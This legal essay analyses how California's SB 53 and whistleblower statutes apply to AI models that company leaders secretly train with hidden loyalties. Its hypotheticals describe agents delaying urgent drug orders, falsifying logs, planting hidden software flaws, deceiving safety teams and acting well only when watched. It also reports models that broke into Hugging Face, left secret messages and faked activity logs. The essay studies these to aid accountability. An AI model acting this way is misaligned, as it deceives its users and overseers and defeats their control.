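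A further objection is that a loyal model does what its developer built it to do. That may mean it doesn't evade its developer's control, although whether the leaders who gave the order count as "the developer" is a separate question. But the model could still evade its user's control. If an accountant works for a client while secretly taking orders from the client's rival, the accountant obeys the rival, but few people would say the client is in control.

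If a company sells an agent as one that follows its customers' instructions, it seems fair to judge the agent's conduct against the control those customers were supposed to have. A more careful version of the objection is that the user never had any control to lose, because developers decide how far a model will follow its users and this developer never put the user in charge. But accepting that objection would let a company deprive the word "user" of its effect by building the evasion into the product.

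### What the neighbouring items suggest

Courts often interpret an item in a list by looking at the items around it, a canon called *noscitur a sociis*. Baxter (1992) explained in *Moore v. California State Bd. of Accountancy* that a court applying this canon will prefer a narrow meaning if a broader one would make other items unnecessary or make the item markedly different from the rest.

The company's lawyer would say that the broad reading makes the item on cyberattacks and crimes unnecessary. Suppose a chief executive approves each attack that a coding agent makes on its customer's network. The item on cyberattacks probably excludes these attacks because a human supervises them, but the broad reading would bring them back into the definition because the agent is evading the customer's control. The legislature's condition about oversight would then make no difference whenever a model deceived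 its user.

That is a real drawback, but the item on cyberattacks would still cover a model whose user tells it to attack a competitor and then leaves it unsupervised, since that model does not evade anyone's control. The item on weapons would still cover a model that helps its user build a weapon.

It is harder to show that the broad reading keeps the three items similar. Building a nuclear weapon and committing murder are grave acts, but a model can mislead a user about something trivial. The committee also says that each kind of conduct reflects an ability that once required expert knowledge, but lying has never required such knowledge.

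The canon is not decisive, however. Baxter declined to apply it in the accountancy case because doing so would have frustrated the legislature's purpose. The statute there banned unlicensed people from using five listed titles and "any other title" likely to be confused with those of licensed accountants. A firm argued that it could use the plain word "accountant", since every listed title added another word to it. The court held that the ban could cover the word alone when it might mislead the public. But that statute had a catch-all phrase, and SB 53's list does not.

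In *Almond Alliance of California v. Fish and Game Commission* (2022), the California Court of Appeal allowed the state to consider bumblebees for protection as "fish". The relevant code defined fish to include invertebrates, among other animals. Agricultural groups argued that the neighbouring words limited this to invertebrates that live in water. The court refused to apply the canon, partly because it had a duty to read the endangered species law liberally.

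An employee's lawyer would cite the bumblebee decision, but it offers limited support. The court relied heavily on the law's history, including the legislature's approval of an earlier decision to protect a land snail. SB 53's history contains nothing as helpful about hidden loyalties. The California Supreme Court declined to review the bumblebee decision, and its chief justice wrote that this neither endorsed nor rejected the reasoning.

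The neighbouring words are probably the best guide to what kind of control the user must lose. "Control" applies to both the developer and the user, so it should mean roughly the same thing for each: the ability to direct, correct and stop the model. A model would then evade its user's control if it secretly did things the user had forbidden or never authorised, but not if it merely gave slanted advice that the user remained free to reject. This intermediate reading gives effect to "or user" without treating every misleading answer as an evasion of control. It would exclude most of the slanted answers in case 1.

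### The objection from ordinary refusals

AI models often refuse requests, and each refusal overrides what the user wants. A company's lawyer could argue that under the broad reading, where overriding a user counts as evading control, ordinary safety features would be a listed form of dangerous conduct.

The simplest reply is that an ordinary refusal is open, while a hidden loyalty is by definition undisclosed. A user who is openly refused knows that the model has not done the task and can rephrase the request, complain or use another product. SB 53 itself allows for companies restricting users, since it requires a developer to publish any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on the use of a new frontier model before releasing it.

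Some safeguards are hidden too, however. A model that suspects a user is making a poison might deliberately give instructions that will not work, without saying so. The user has then lost control in much the same way as the victim of a hidden loyalty. But this safeguard makes mass casualties less likely, so it would not meet the definition's harm threshold. A model that secretly steers shoppers towards its developer's products may also be evading the shoppers' control, but it will not usually put lives at risk.

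The company could fairly object that if the harm threshold alone determines which cases are covered, the list of three kinds of conduct hardly limits anything. The intermediate reading partly answers this objection because it requires secret action beyond what the user authorised.

In the nightclub case, the lawyer defending the lower court's ruling raised a similar worry, that a broad reading would turn "everyday workplace disputes" into whistleblower claims. Liu answered in the opinion that employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation, which excludes mere disagreements over policy or discretionary decisions. SB 53 uses the same standard, so it would not protect an engineer who simply thinks that a model refuses too much.

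### An agent at a medicine wholesaler

Suppose an AI company plans to sell an agent to wholesalers that supply hospitals with medicines. The agent is supposed to allocate scarce drugs by medical need, ask a pharmacist before delaying any urgent order, and log every change. The AI company's chief executive has secretly invested in one wholesaler and orders staff to train the agent to weaken that wholesaler's rivals.

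Before release, a covered employee finds the training data and the results of an internal test. In the test, the agent was working for a rival wholesaler during a simulated shortage. It delayed urgent orders without asking the pharmacist and entered false reasons in the log.

Delaying a delivery is not a cyberattack, and it would be hard to prove that it was one of the four listed crimes. The employee would therefore depend on the item about evading control.

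| What the employee must have reasonable cause to believe | Position in this example |
|---|---|
| The company develops, stores, uses or deploys a foundation model | Met, because the company is already training the agent. |
| The model would evade its user's control | Met on the broad and intermediate readings, because the agent skips the required approval and falsifies the log. Not met if the model must escape its developer as well. |
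| The risk is foreseeable and material | Partly met. The test makes delays foreseeable, but the employee needs evidence that they would happen in real use. |
| The model would materially contribute to the harm | Needs proof. Shortages have other causes, and hospitals may find the drugs elsewhere. |
| The harm would be large enough and arise from a single incident | Needs proof. It depends on which drugs the agent delays, for how long and for how many patients. |
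| No exclusion applies | Probably met. The risk does not come from publicly available information or lawful federal activity. |
| There is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety | Needs proof. Evidence that the agent would delay a particular life-saving drug would help. |

The deception is the easiest part to show, and the scale of the harm is much harder. Because the harm must come from a single incident, the report could fail even if many patients would die. The Institute for Law & AI warns that hundreds of deaths might not qualify if they happened through separate channels and at different times. Delays at thirty hospitals over a winter might count as thirty incidents, or as one because the same shortage and the same agent caused them all.

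The example would be weaker if the agent only recommended delays and a pharmacist approved each one. The agent would still be lying about its reasons, but it would be within its operator's boundaries under the definition in *The Missing Boundary*. An employee should therefore look for evidence that the model exceeds its permissions and hides this, as well as evidence of whom it favours.

The employee may be protected even if the broad reading is wrong. In the nightclub case, Liu wrote that section 1102.5 does not protect employees who "unreasonably believe" that their information shows a violation, which implies that it can protect those who are reasonably mistaken. If courts treat mistakes about what SB 53 means the same way, the words "or user" could help an employee even before a judge who prefers the narrow reading.

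## Reporting the loyalty as a violation of the Act itself

An employee who cannot show that a loyal model endangers more than 50 people or a billion dollars of property can still look for a breach of SB 53's transparency chapter. Most of that chapter concerns documents and procedures, so the size of any eventual harm matters much less. If a chief executive skips an approval step that the company has promised to follow, the employee can report the breach even if the model only flatters the chief executive.

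A violation also gives the state clearer grounds to act. California's Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer that violates the transparency chapter, but the Institute for Law & AI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene over a danger that breaks no law.

SB 53 does not ban hidden loyalties or require a company to disclose them as such, so the employee has to find a duty that the company broke by creating the loyalty or keeping it secret.

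### The duties and whom they bind

The California Legislature placed most of the duties on large frontier developers. These are the ones that a hidden loyalty is most likely to affect:

| Duty | Who must comply |
|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework, put it into practice and comply with it | Large frontier developers |
| Describe in the framework how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes by insiders or outsiders | Large frontier developers |
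| Describe in the framework the internal governance that makes sure staff carry out its procedures | Large frontier developers |
| State a new model's intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use, by the time of release | All frontier developers |
| Summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk from a new model, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large frontier developers |
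| Send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | All frontier developers |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about following the framework | Large frontier developers |

The Institute for Law & AI describes the ban on false statements as a rule for large developers, but the part about catastrophic risk applies to every frontier developer. This could matter at xAI, which the Institute did not count as a large developer. If that is still true, xAI's employees could report a false statement about catastrophic risk but not a violation of the company's own framework.

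### Breaking the company's own framework

A large frontier developer must comply with the framework it publishes, so a company that sets itself strict rules breaks the law if it ignores them. SB 53 lists ten topics the framework must address. Of these, internal governance and the security of unreleased weights bear most directly on an order from company leaders.

The framework must describe how the company protects weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The company's lawyer would say that the chief executive authorised the change. The strength of that argument should depend on the company's own rules. If the framework gives the decision to a committee, an order from the chief executive does not replace the committee's approval. If the framework lets the chief executive approve changes alone, the change was probably authorised, even if the motive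 was bad.

The employee's case is stronger because the order came from company leaders. The company must describe its security practices and follow them, but it does not have to guarantee that nobody ever tampers with a model. It may therefore have kept its promises even if a rogue engineer defeats the controls, but it breaks them if the chief executive tells staff to switch the controls off.

The governance duty works similarly. If a framework requires a compliance team to check each training run and the chief executive tells the team to skip one, the company has failed to follow its framework, even if the run turns out to be harmless.

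The company could also argue that SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, so bypassing a protocol to slant a model's political answers is not a violation. This argument is weak if the protocol applies to every change, because reviewers cannot tell which changes are dangerous until they review them. It is much stronger if the framework requires approval only for certain changes, such as those that affect a model's knowledge of biology.

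### What the companies have promised

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company screens and trains its employees and contractors and monitors for "anomalous activity". It also says the company protects unreleased weights with encryption, monitoring and access controls such as "multi-party approval".

The document also covers some of what a loyal model might do. OpenAI's definition of harmful manipulation includes "election interference" and campaigns to "undermine democratic processes". Its definition of loss of control includes a model that evades the controls of its developer "or user". Its examples of models with dangerous abilities include one that can insert "hidden vulnerabilities that survive expert review".

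But an employee would struggle to find a firm promise in these passages. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", sets out no risk tiers for it and prefers monitoring models after release to testing them beforehand. The risk assessments cover released models and, in some cases, models used internally. OpenAI does not mention backdoors, or the possibility that its own leaders might train a model to serve them.

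Anthropic's equivalent is its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it describes as covering "the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control", as well as the protection of model weights. A later Anthropic page adds harmful manipulation to the list. Sabotage is the most relevant of these, because a model with a hidden loyalty could secretly damage its users' work.

Some of Anthropic's most relevant commitments are outside its compliance framework. In a May 2025 report on a security standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic listed two-party authorisation and change management protocols, the kind of controls a leader would have to get around. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical forum post, quotes an older version of the policy that treated "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" as out of scope. Anthropic revised the policy in February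 2026. According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy now requires protection against insiders and recommends that the industry extend this "up to and including the CEO".

That recommendation addresses orders from company leaders, but Anthropic calls the scaling policy "voluntary" and uses the compliance framework to meet its duties under SB 53. An employee who reports only a breach of the scaling policy has therefore not reported a violation of the Act.

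OpenAI has made a similar distinction, though less clearly. When it released its governance framework on 28 May, OpenAI (2026) explained that its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. However, the governance framework refers readers to an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* for details of how OpenAI decides to release models. An employee could argue that this reference makes the appendix binding too.

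Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also have safety policies, which are covered in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. As Anthropic's example shows, a company's best-known safety policy is not necessarily its framework under SB 53. Employees at these companies would need to establish which document is their employer's SB 53 framework, whether the order bypassed a control in it, and whether anyone has the power to waive that control.

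Companies can also weaken their promises. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development in certain circumstances. SB 53 allows a large developer to change its framework as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days.

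A leader could exploit this by deleting an approval step from the framework and then ordering the loyalty. It is unclear which version would bind the company until it publishes the change. The employee has the better argument, which is that the old version would, because the Act describes the framework a company must comply with as one it publishes. The company would also have to justify the change publicly, which would attract attention. At OpenAI, material updates go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

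### A chief executive who skips the approvals

Suppose a large frontier developer promises in its framework that the heads of research, security and safety must all approve any change to the training of an unreleased frontier model. The chief executive owns a stake in an energy company and wants the next model to favour that company in its advice about energy policy. An engineer follows the chief executive's order to add 4,000 examples to the training data, using an administrator's account that does not require approvals. The company releases the model a month later and states in its transparency report that it followed its framework throughout.

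Another engineer, who maintains the computing cluster, notices a training run with no approvals. She does not know what the training examples are for. Even if she did, the danger category probably would not cover slanted policy advice.

She can still point to two violations of the Act, the company's failure to comply with its framework and its later false statement that it had complied. The training log and the missing approvals are good evidence of both, and she can present this evidence without explaining what the loyalty does or whom it serves.

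Small changes to the facts would make her case harder:

- **The chief executive obtains all three approvals by lying.** The form describes the examples as corrections of factual errors. The company has followed the procedure on paper, so the engineer would have to argue that nobody can approve a change without knowing what it is.
- **The framework contains an exception.** If the chief executive may waive approval "in urgent cases", the company will say that this case was urgent. If the chief executive may waive it for any reason, there is probably no breach.
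- **The promise is only an example.** OpenAI mentions multi-party approval as one of several access controls for weights and does not promise it for every change to training. If its leaders skipped the approval once but kept the encryption and the logs, OpenAI could say that it had kept its word.

The last problem will be common, because SB 53 requires a company only to describe "how" it approaches each topic. An employee could report a framework that leaves out a topic, since that violates the Act, but a framework that covers the topic in two vague sentences may well comply. According to the Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, how detailed frameworks should be is one of the choices California faces as it puts the law into practice.

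### Undisclosed purposes and missing test results

Any frontier developer that releases a new frontier model must publish the model's intended uses. If the leaders secretly intend the model to serve them, the employee could say that the company has left out one of those uses.

This argument works better for some loyalties than for others. In case 4, the leaders train a model to drop its safeguards for the principal, so that the principal can use it in ways nobody else can. That is an intended use in the ordinary sense. In case 1, members of the public ask the model questions, and the slant affects its answers. A court might well decide that answering questions is the intended use and that the slant is only a feature of the answers. The statute lists intended uses alongside release dates and supported languages, which suggests that the legislature had an ordinary product description in mind.

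Leaders could also avoid this duty by keeping the model inside the company, because the report is due only when the company makes a new or substantially modified frontier model available to a third party. Giving an existing model a loyalty through a small amount of extra training might not count as a substantial modification. Each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides which modifications are substantial.

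The duty to summarise risk assessments has a similar gap. A large developer must summarise the assessments it carried out under its framework, but if nobody tested for a hidden loyalty, there is no result to summarise. The summaries of internal risks that it sends to the Office of Emergency Services have the same gap.

The employee is in a much stronger position if somebody did test for a hidden loyalty. Suppose a safety team finds that a coding model plants weaknesses in a competitor's software, and the chief executive has the finding removed before release. The summary then misrepresents the results of the assessment, which the company's power to redact does not allow. The company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the full text for five years.

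### False statements about risk

The ban on false statements is broader than the duty to follow the framework. It is not limited to the documents that SB 53 requires, so it could cover a press release, a blog post or a confidential summary for the state. Breaking a voluntary policy does not violate the Act, but falsely telling the public that the company follows it might, if the policy concerns catastrophic risk.

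Companies make detailed public claims about their models' goals. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for instance, has a section headed "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals". There is no reason to think this claim was false. But if another developer's leaders had secretly trained a model to sabotage power stations, a similar claim about that model would be false and would concern catastrophic risk.

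The employee can report a false statement about catastrophic risk without proving that the model poses one. If a company says its tests for sabotage found none when they did find some, the statement is false however unlikely a disaster is. A general claim that the risk is "low" is harder to disprove, because the employee has to show that the risk is higher.

The main limit is the subject of the statement. Suppose a company advertises its chatbot as politically neutral after its leaders have trained it to favour one party. The claim is false, but it is not about catastrophic risk, so it does not violate SB 53. The result might be different if the company had promised in its framework to test for political manipulation and then falsely said it had. That would be a false statement about following the framework, although the company could reply that the promise went beyond catastrophic risk and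 was never part of the framework SB 53 requires.

SB 53 also exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A safety team that doesn't know about the loyalty might test the model honestly, find nothing and say so in the company's safety report. The company would then argue that its statement was honest and reasonable, while the employee would reply that the chief executive knew it was false.

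Courts usually treat a senior officer's knowledge as the company's knowledge, which favours the employee. They sometimes make an exception for an officer who acts entirely against the company's interests. A company might rely on that exception if the loyalty served only the chief executive, but that would be harder if the loyalty also helped the company against its rivals.

The exemption applies only to statements. A company that breaks its framework in good faith has still broken it.

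### Employees outside the safety team

The engineer who maintains the computing cluster may not be a covered employee, because her job is not clearly to manage the risk of critical safety incidents. She can instead rely on Labor Code section 1102.5, the general whistleblower statute, which protects any employee who reports a violation of the transparency chapter.

Section 1102.5 also lets employees report to more recipients than section 1107.1 does. According to the Institute for Law & AI, an employee may report to any government or law enforcement agency, not just the Attorney General or a federal authority. The Institute thinks all employees can most likely also use the company's anonymous internal process to report violations. An employee who sues over retaliation benefits from a similar shift in the burden of proof.

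A report under section 1102.5 does not have to concern SB 53. For example, a company that sells a secretly partisan chatbot as neutral may be breaking consumer-protection law, and an employee with reasonable cause to believe this could report it.

Timing can be a problem, however. SB 53 protects a report that the developer "has violated" the transparency chapter. An employee who learns on Monday that the chief executive plans to bypass the approvals on Friday does not yet have a violation to report. The company might already have broken its framework in another way, such as by giving the engineer an account that avoids the controls, but the employee would need evidence of that.

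Section 1102.5 partly fills this gap by protecting employees who refuse to take part in an activity that would violate the law. The engineer who received the order on Sunday could have refused it on the ground that training the model without the three approvals would violate the framework. If she was right, the company could not lawfully punish her for refusing.

### Penalties and the first complaints

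A large frontier developer that violates the transparency chapter faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. That is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest company in this category. Smaller frontier developers face no penalty under the chapter. Their false statements about catastrophic risk are still violations, so an employee who reports them is protected.

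Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Employees can sue over retaliation, but neither they nor the model's users can sue over the company's violation of its framework. This arrangement is common in California. Of the AI and privacy laws from the 2026 session reviewed in WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), only one, a law on chatbots and children, gives the people it protects a new right to sue. An employee's protection does not depend on whether the Attorney General acts, because the test is what the employee had reasonable cause to believe.

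There seems to be no public record of the Attorney General suing a developer under SB 53, but a watchdog group alleged a violation within weeks of the law taking effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February.

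OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex a "high" cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. The Midas Project argued that this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. It said its tests showed that GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the ability.

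OpenAI also called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the new model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, responded that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled any doubt before the release. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

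The dispute shows that compliance can depend on a few words in a framework. An honest and reasonable belief in its own reading could excuse OpenAI for a mistaken statement about compliance, but not for failing to apply safeguards that the framework required. An OpenAI employee who had reported the missing safeguards would probably have had reasonable cause, because outside specialists read the framework the same way.

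The Midas Project could make its complaint because OpenAI had published both the framework and the safety report. Outsiders would have much less evidence of a hidden loyalty ordered by a company's leaders, because the published documents would look normal.

Officials in other states have also put pressure on OpenAI, though not under SB 53. On 3 August, after the company's models broke into Hugging Face, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They said that OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, told it to preserve its records, and demanded that it not punish staff for "reporting any unlawful or harmful activities". California's Attorney General did not sign the letter. The demand covers some reports of harmful activity that SB 53 does not protect, but the letter gives employees no new legal rights.

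Starting in January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymous, combined information about the reports received from covered employees. The Attorney General does not have to include reports from other employees under section 1102.5, so the engineer's complaint about the missing approvals might never appear.

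## Critical safety incidents when the company's leaders gave the order

The engineer in the previous example had to find a promise that her company had made and broken. But the transparency chapter also requires every frontier developer, regardless of its size or promises, to tell the state about each "critical safety incident" involving its frontier models. An employee can report a failure to do so as a violation.

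SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If a developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the Office needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can report incidents through the same online portal, according to the Office's web page on the law, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The Office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

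The whistleblower chapter has its own version of the definition of "critical safety incident," which it uses only to determine who is a covered employee. The transparency chapter's version determines whether a company had to report an event.

### The four kinds of incident

In case 3, the leaders of a frontier developer had staff retrain a coding model to plant weaknesses in an electricity company's software. Suppose that a year later one of those weaknesses makes the controls at a substation fail, and a technician suffers serious burns, the first injury the sabotage has caused.

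| Kind of incident | Harm needed before the company must report | The technician's burns |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or unauthorised modification or removal of them | Death or bodily injury | Qualify if the retraining was "unauthorized" |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Probably more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property loss | Do not qualify, because the harm is too small |
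| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | Probably do not qualify, because the model did what the leaders wanted |
| A model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Not needed, though they may help to show the risk |

A single injury is enough for the first kind, so an event can be a critical safety incident without being close to a catastrophe. If the fault had destroyed a transformer and hurt nobody, the event could still have met the Labor Code's definition, which also counts property loss. But the company would not have had to report it as an incident of this kind.

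Retraining a finished model plainly counts as modifying its weights. If the leaders instead built the loyalty into the original training, the company could argue that there was no earlier model to modify. The employee could reply that SB 53 defines a weight as a number "adjusted through training", so every training step modifies the weights.

The second kind of critical safety incident is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk." Who gave the order does not directly matter here. The harm must come from a catastrophic risk, so the arguments about human oversight and the user's control apply again. It is less clear whether an attack that could have killed hundreds of people but killed ten would count. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) seems to assume that the harm must reach the full threshold, although the definition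 could perhaps include a disaster that staff stopped halfway.

The third kind of incident fits an ordered loyalty badly. Its definition refers to "loss of control" without mentioning the user, and leaders who can still direct the model have not lost control of it. But they might lose control later. For example, a model with a broad loyalty might respond to an instruction to weaken a rival by cutting the power to the rival's whole district. If the leaders could not stop it and anyone was injured, the event would be an incident of this kind.

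Only the fourth kind can apply before anyone is harmed. Arnold and Llerena applied it to the July break-in at Hugging Face. They thought OpenAI's models might have deceived OpenAI, but the public reports at the time did not show whether the models had tried to hide their actions. They considered the hardest element to satisfy to be the requirement that the incident demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the break-in had injured nobody and done limited financial damage.

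The fourth kind also excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported that this exclusion covered the break-in because the models were being tested at the time. Arnold and Llerena disagreed. The wording supports them, because "this behavior" means deceiving the developer, whereas the test measured how well the models could hack.

The only official reading so far seems to be a remark by Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, who told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. His remark covered one event and came before some of the most relevant evidence. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published an investigation which found that the models had left one another secret messages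 and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is a deceptive technique in any ordinary sense of the term. Attorney General Rob Bonta has also announced an investigation into the break-in, which may produce a fuller reading.

A loyal model that behaves well whenever the safety team is watching would be deceiving that team at least as clearly. But the exclusion for evaluations could weaken an employee's case. If the team tests whether the model will hide a loyalty, and it does, the company can say the test was designed to elicit that behavior. Evidence from ordinary monitoring would be safer for her to rely on. She would also need to show an increase in catastrophic risk, which is plausible for hidden flaws in power station software but very hard for slanted political answers.

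For most ordered loyalties, then, the duty to report will depend on the first or fourth kind of critical safety incident. The first requires an "unauthorized" change, and the fourth requires deception "against the frontier developer". The company can argue that neither requirement is met because its chief executive ordered the loyalty.

### Whether the chief executive's order makes the change authorised

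A company can act only through people, so the law needs rules about whose acts count as the company's. California's main rule is in the Civil Code, reproduced in Justia's *Mutual Obligations Of Principals And Third Persons* (2010). Under this rule, an agent (here, a person who acts for someone else) represents the company within the scope of the agent's "actual or ostensible authority". Actual authority is the power the company has given the agent, and ostensible authority is the power the company has led outsiders to believe the agent has.

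The company has a strong initial argument that the training run was authorised. Boards normally let the chief executive run the business, and deciding how to train a product is a large part of running an AI company. Few boards vote on individual training runs, so this one was not unauthorised just because the directors never heard of it.

A chief executive's authority has limits, though. The company may have put some of them in writing, for example in a framework or board resolution that gives a safety committee the final decision on changes to a model. Others come from the job itself, because officers have authority to run the company for its benefit and owe it a legal duty of loyalty. A chief executive who uses the company's computers and staff to build a model that secretly enriches the chief executive has exceeded that authority, much like one who buys a holiday home with company money.

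The company might instead argue that the engineer who retrained the model had a valid login and permission to change the weights. That should not be enough, because the duty to secure unreleased weights also covers "unauthorized modification" by insiders, who usually have valid logins.

Ostensible authority doesn't help the company much either. An engineer may reasonably assume that an order from the chief executive is proper, and this is a good reason not to blame the engineer. But the definition of the incident depends on whether somebody with the power to authorise the change did so, not on whether the change looked authorised to the person making it.

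### Whether a company can be deceived when its chief executive knows

For the fourth kind of incident, the company would instead argue that the model did not deceive it, because its chief executive knew that the model was hiding a loyalty from the safety team and the law treats what the chief executive knows as known to the company.

Lawyers call this rule imputation. *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott, 2003) explains that imputation matters when an organisation's rights and duties towards outsiders depend on knowledge of a fact, and notes its reputation for being disorderly. Under California's version, section 2332 of the Civil Code, an employer and agent both have notice of anything either of them knows and should, in good faith and with ordinary care, tell the other (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

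But the section begins "As against a principal", and in this branch of law the "principal" is the company, not the person a loyal model serves. Outsiders can use the rule against a company. The section does not give the company a way to benefit from a secret its own chief executive kept from it, such as by claiming to have known about the deception in order to avoid reporting it.

On this reading, imputation mostly helps the employee. The 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. The company may say its safety team traced the technician's burns to the model only last week. But if the chief executive read about the accident in the news and immediately understood its cause, the employee can argue that the company discovered the incident that day.

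But a court might refuse to impute the chief executive's knowledge to the company for anyone's benefit. *Lucas v. Pollock*, a 1992 California appellate decision that Alexi excerpts, quotes an earlier ruling that imputation protects only "a third person dealing with the agent", who is entitled to rely on what the agent knows. Neither the state nor the employee has done business with the chief executive in the relevant sense. If a court applied this limit strictly, the company would lose its defence to the fourth kind of incident, and the employee would lose the early date of discovery and part of the argument that the company's public statements were dishonest.

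California courts have sometimes treated a manager's fraud as the company's own. In *Uecker v. Zentil* (2016), a bankruptcy trustee sued an attorney after the failed company's managers had run a fraud. The California Court of Appeal held that the trustee could not sue because the company itself had shared in the wrongdoing and so could not have sued over it.

A later case went further. JURIST's *California Court to Shareholders*, a commentary by the current chief executive of the company that lost, describes how a former chief executive embezzled millions of dollars while serving as the company's only officer and director. The company sued the auditor who had certified its false accounts and won a jury verdict. The trial judge threw out the verdict, reasoning that the former chief executive effectively was the company, and the appeal court agreed, even though more than 100 innocent people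 also owned shares.

As expected from its author, the commentary calls this a serious misapplication of the law. More important here, the party that benefited in both cases was an outsider who used the managers' fraud against the company. Neither case supports letting a company use its chief executive's secret to escape a duty to the public.

The company's better argument is based on authority rather than knowledge. Many companies send their staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks. The emails deceive the staff, but nobody would say they deceive the company, because the company decided to send them. By this reasoning, if the chief executive had authority to build a model that fools the safety team, the model is no more "against" the company than the emails are. The comparison works well for an exercise that the company later reveals and learns from, but it is much weaker when the model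 permanently defeats the company's safety checks and the people responsible for them never find out.

### Officers who act only for themselves

Imputation has an exception for an officer who has turned against the company. *4.13 Adverse Interest Exception* is the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction on this exception for federal courts in California and other western states. Under the instruction, an officer's acts are not the company's acts if the officer acted "solely" for their own purposes or those of a third party. A California state court would not have to follow the instruction, but it is a useful summary.

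The exception is narrow. The comment to the instruction quotes a decision requiring the officer to "completely abandon" the company's interests. Even then, the company may be liable for acts within the officer's authority if it knowingly received a benefit, if the officer was the only one in charge, or if the person suing dealt with the officer in good faith.

A chief executive who trains a model to praise an energy company in which they secretly own shares might meet this test, but many of the hidden loyalties that leaders order will benefit both the leader and the AI company.

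The exception also makes it harder for the company to defend itself against both charges at once. It could defend a false safety report by arguing that the chief executive acted alone and for private reasons, so the company itself spoke honestly. But if that is true, the company did not decide to retrain the model, and it is difficult to call the retraining authorised. If the company argues instead that the chief executive acted on its behalf, it has a stronger defence to the charge of an unreported incident but a weaker one to the charge of a false statement. Lawyers may argue in the alternative, and the two questions might come up in separate cases, but an employee who reports both violations together makes it harder for the company to give a different account for each.

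### Orders the board approved and orders hidden from it

Suppose that the directors receive an honest description of the plan for the coding model, including that it will plant weaknesses in an electricity company's software and hide them from the safety team. They discuss the plan and vote for it. The retraining is then authorised in any ordinary sense of the word. The safety team has been fooled, but it is only one department, and the directors, who are in charge of the company, knew the whole plan.

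The employee could argue that no board has the power to authorise a breach of SB 53. A board vote does not make the breach lawful, but companies do break the law deliberately, and courts treat those acts as the company's own. "Unauthorized" would also be a strange word for the legislature to choose if it meant "unlawful". This employee would do better to report a breach of the framework or a false statement.

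Now suppose that the chief executive gives the order to two engineers, tells the directors that the run is routine maintenance and has the engineers enter a false description in the training log. The framework reserves such changes for a safety committee, but nobody tells the committee about this one. The change goes beyond the chief executive's authority, and the model and the chief executive are both deceiving everybody else who is supposed to control the company. On these facts, the employee has the stronger argument on both kinds of incident.

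It is odd that a conspiracy involving the whole board would produce fewer reportable incidents than one involving a single executive. A court might avoid this result by reading "the frontier developer" in the fourth kind of incident to mean the organisation and its established safety controls rather than the people who run it. This reading has some support in the purpose of the reporting system, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described as making sure that "severe or high-risk events are tracked". Still, it is a stretch to say that a plan deceived a company whose directors all voted for it.

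Real cases are likely to be less clear. The chair of the board may know while the other directors do not. The board may have passed a resolution years ago letting the chief executive approve any training run. A founder may control enough votes to replace any director who objects, which makes the company more like the one in the embezzlement case. If the founder is the only director, there is nobody else on the board to deceive. But most large developers have several directors, and a court should find it harder to treat one officer as the company when that officer has had to lie to the other directors.

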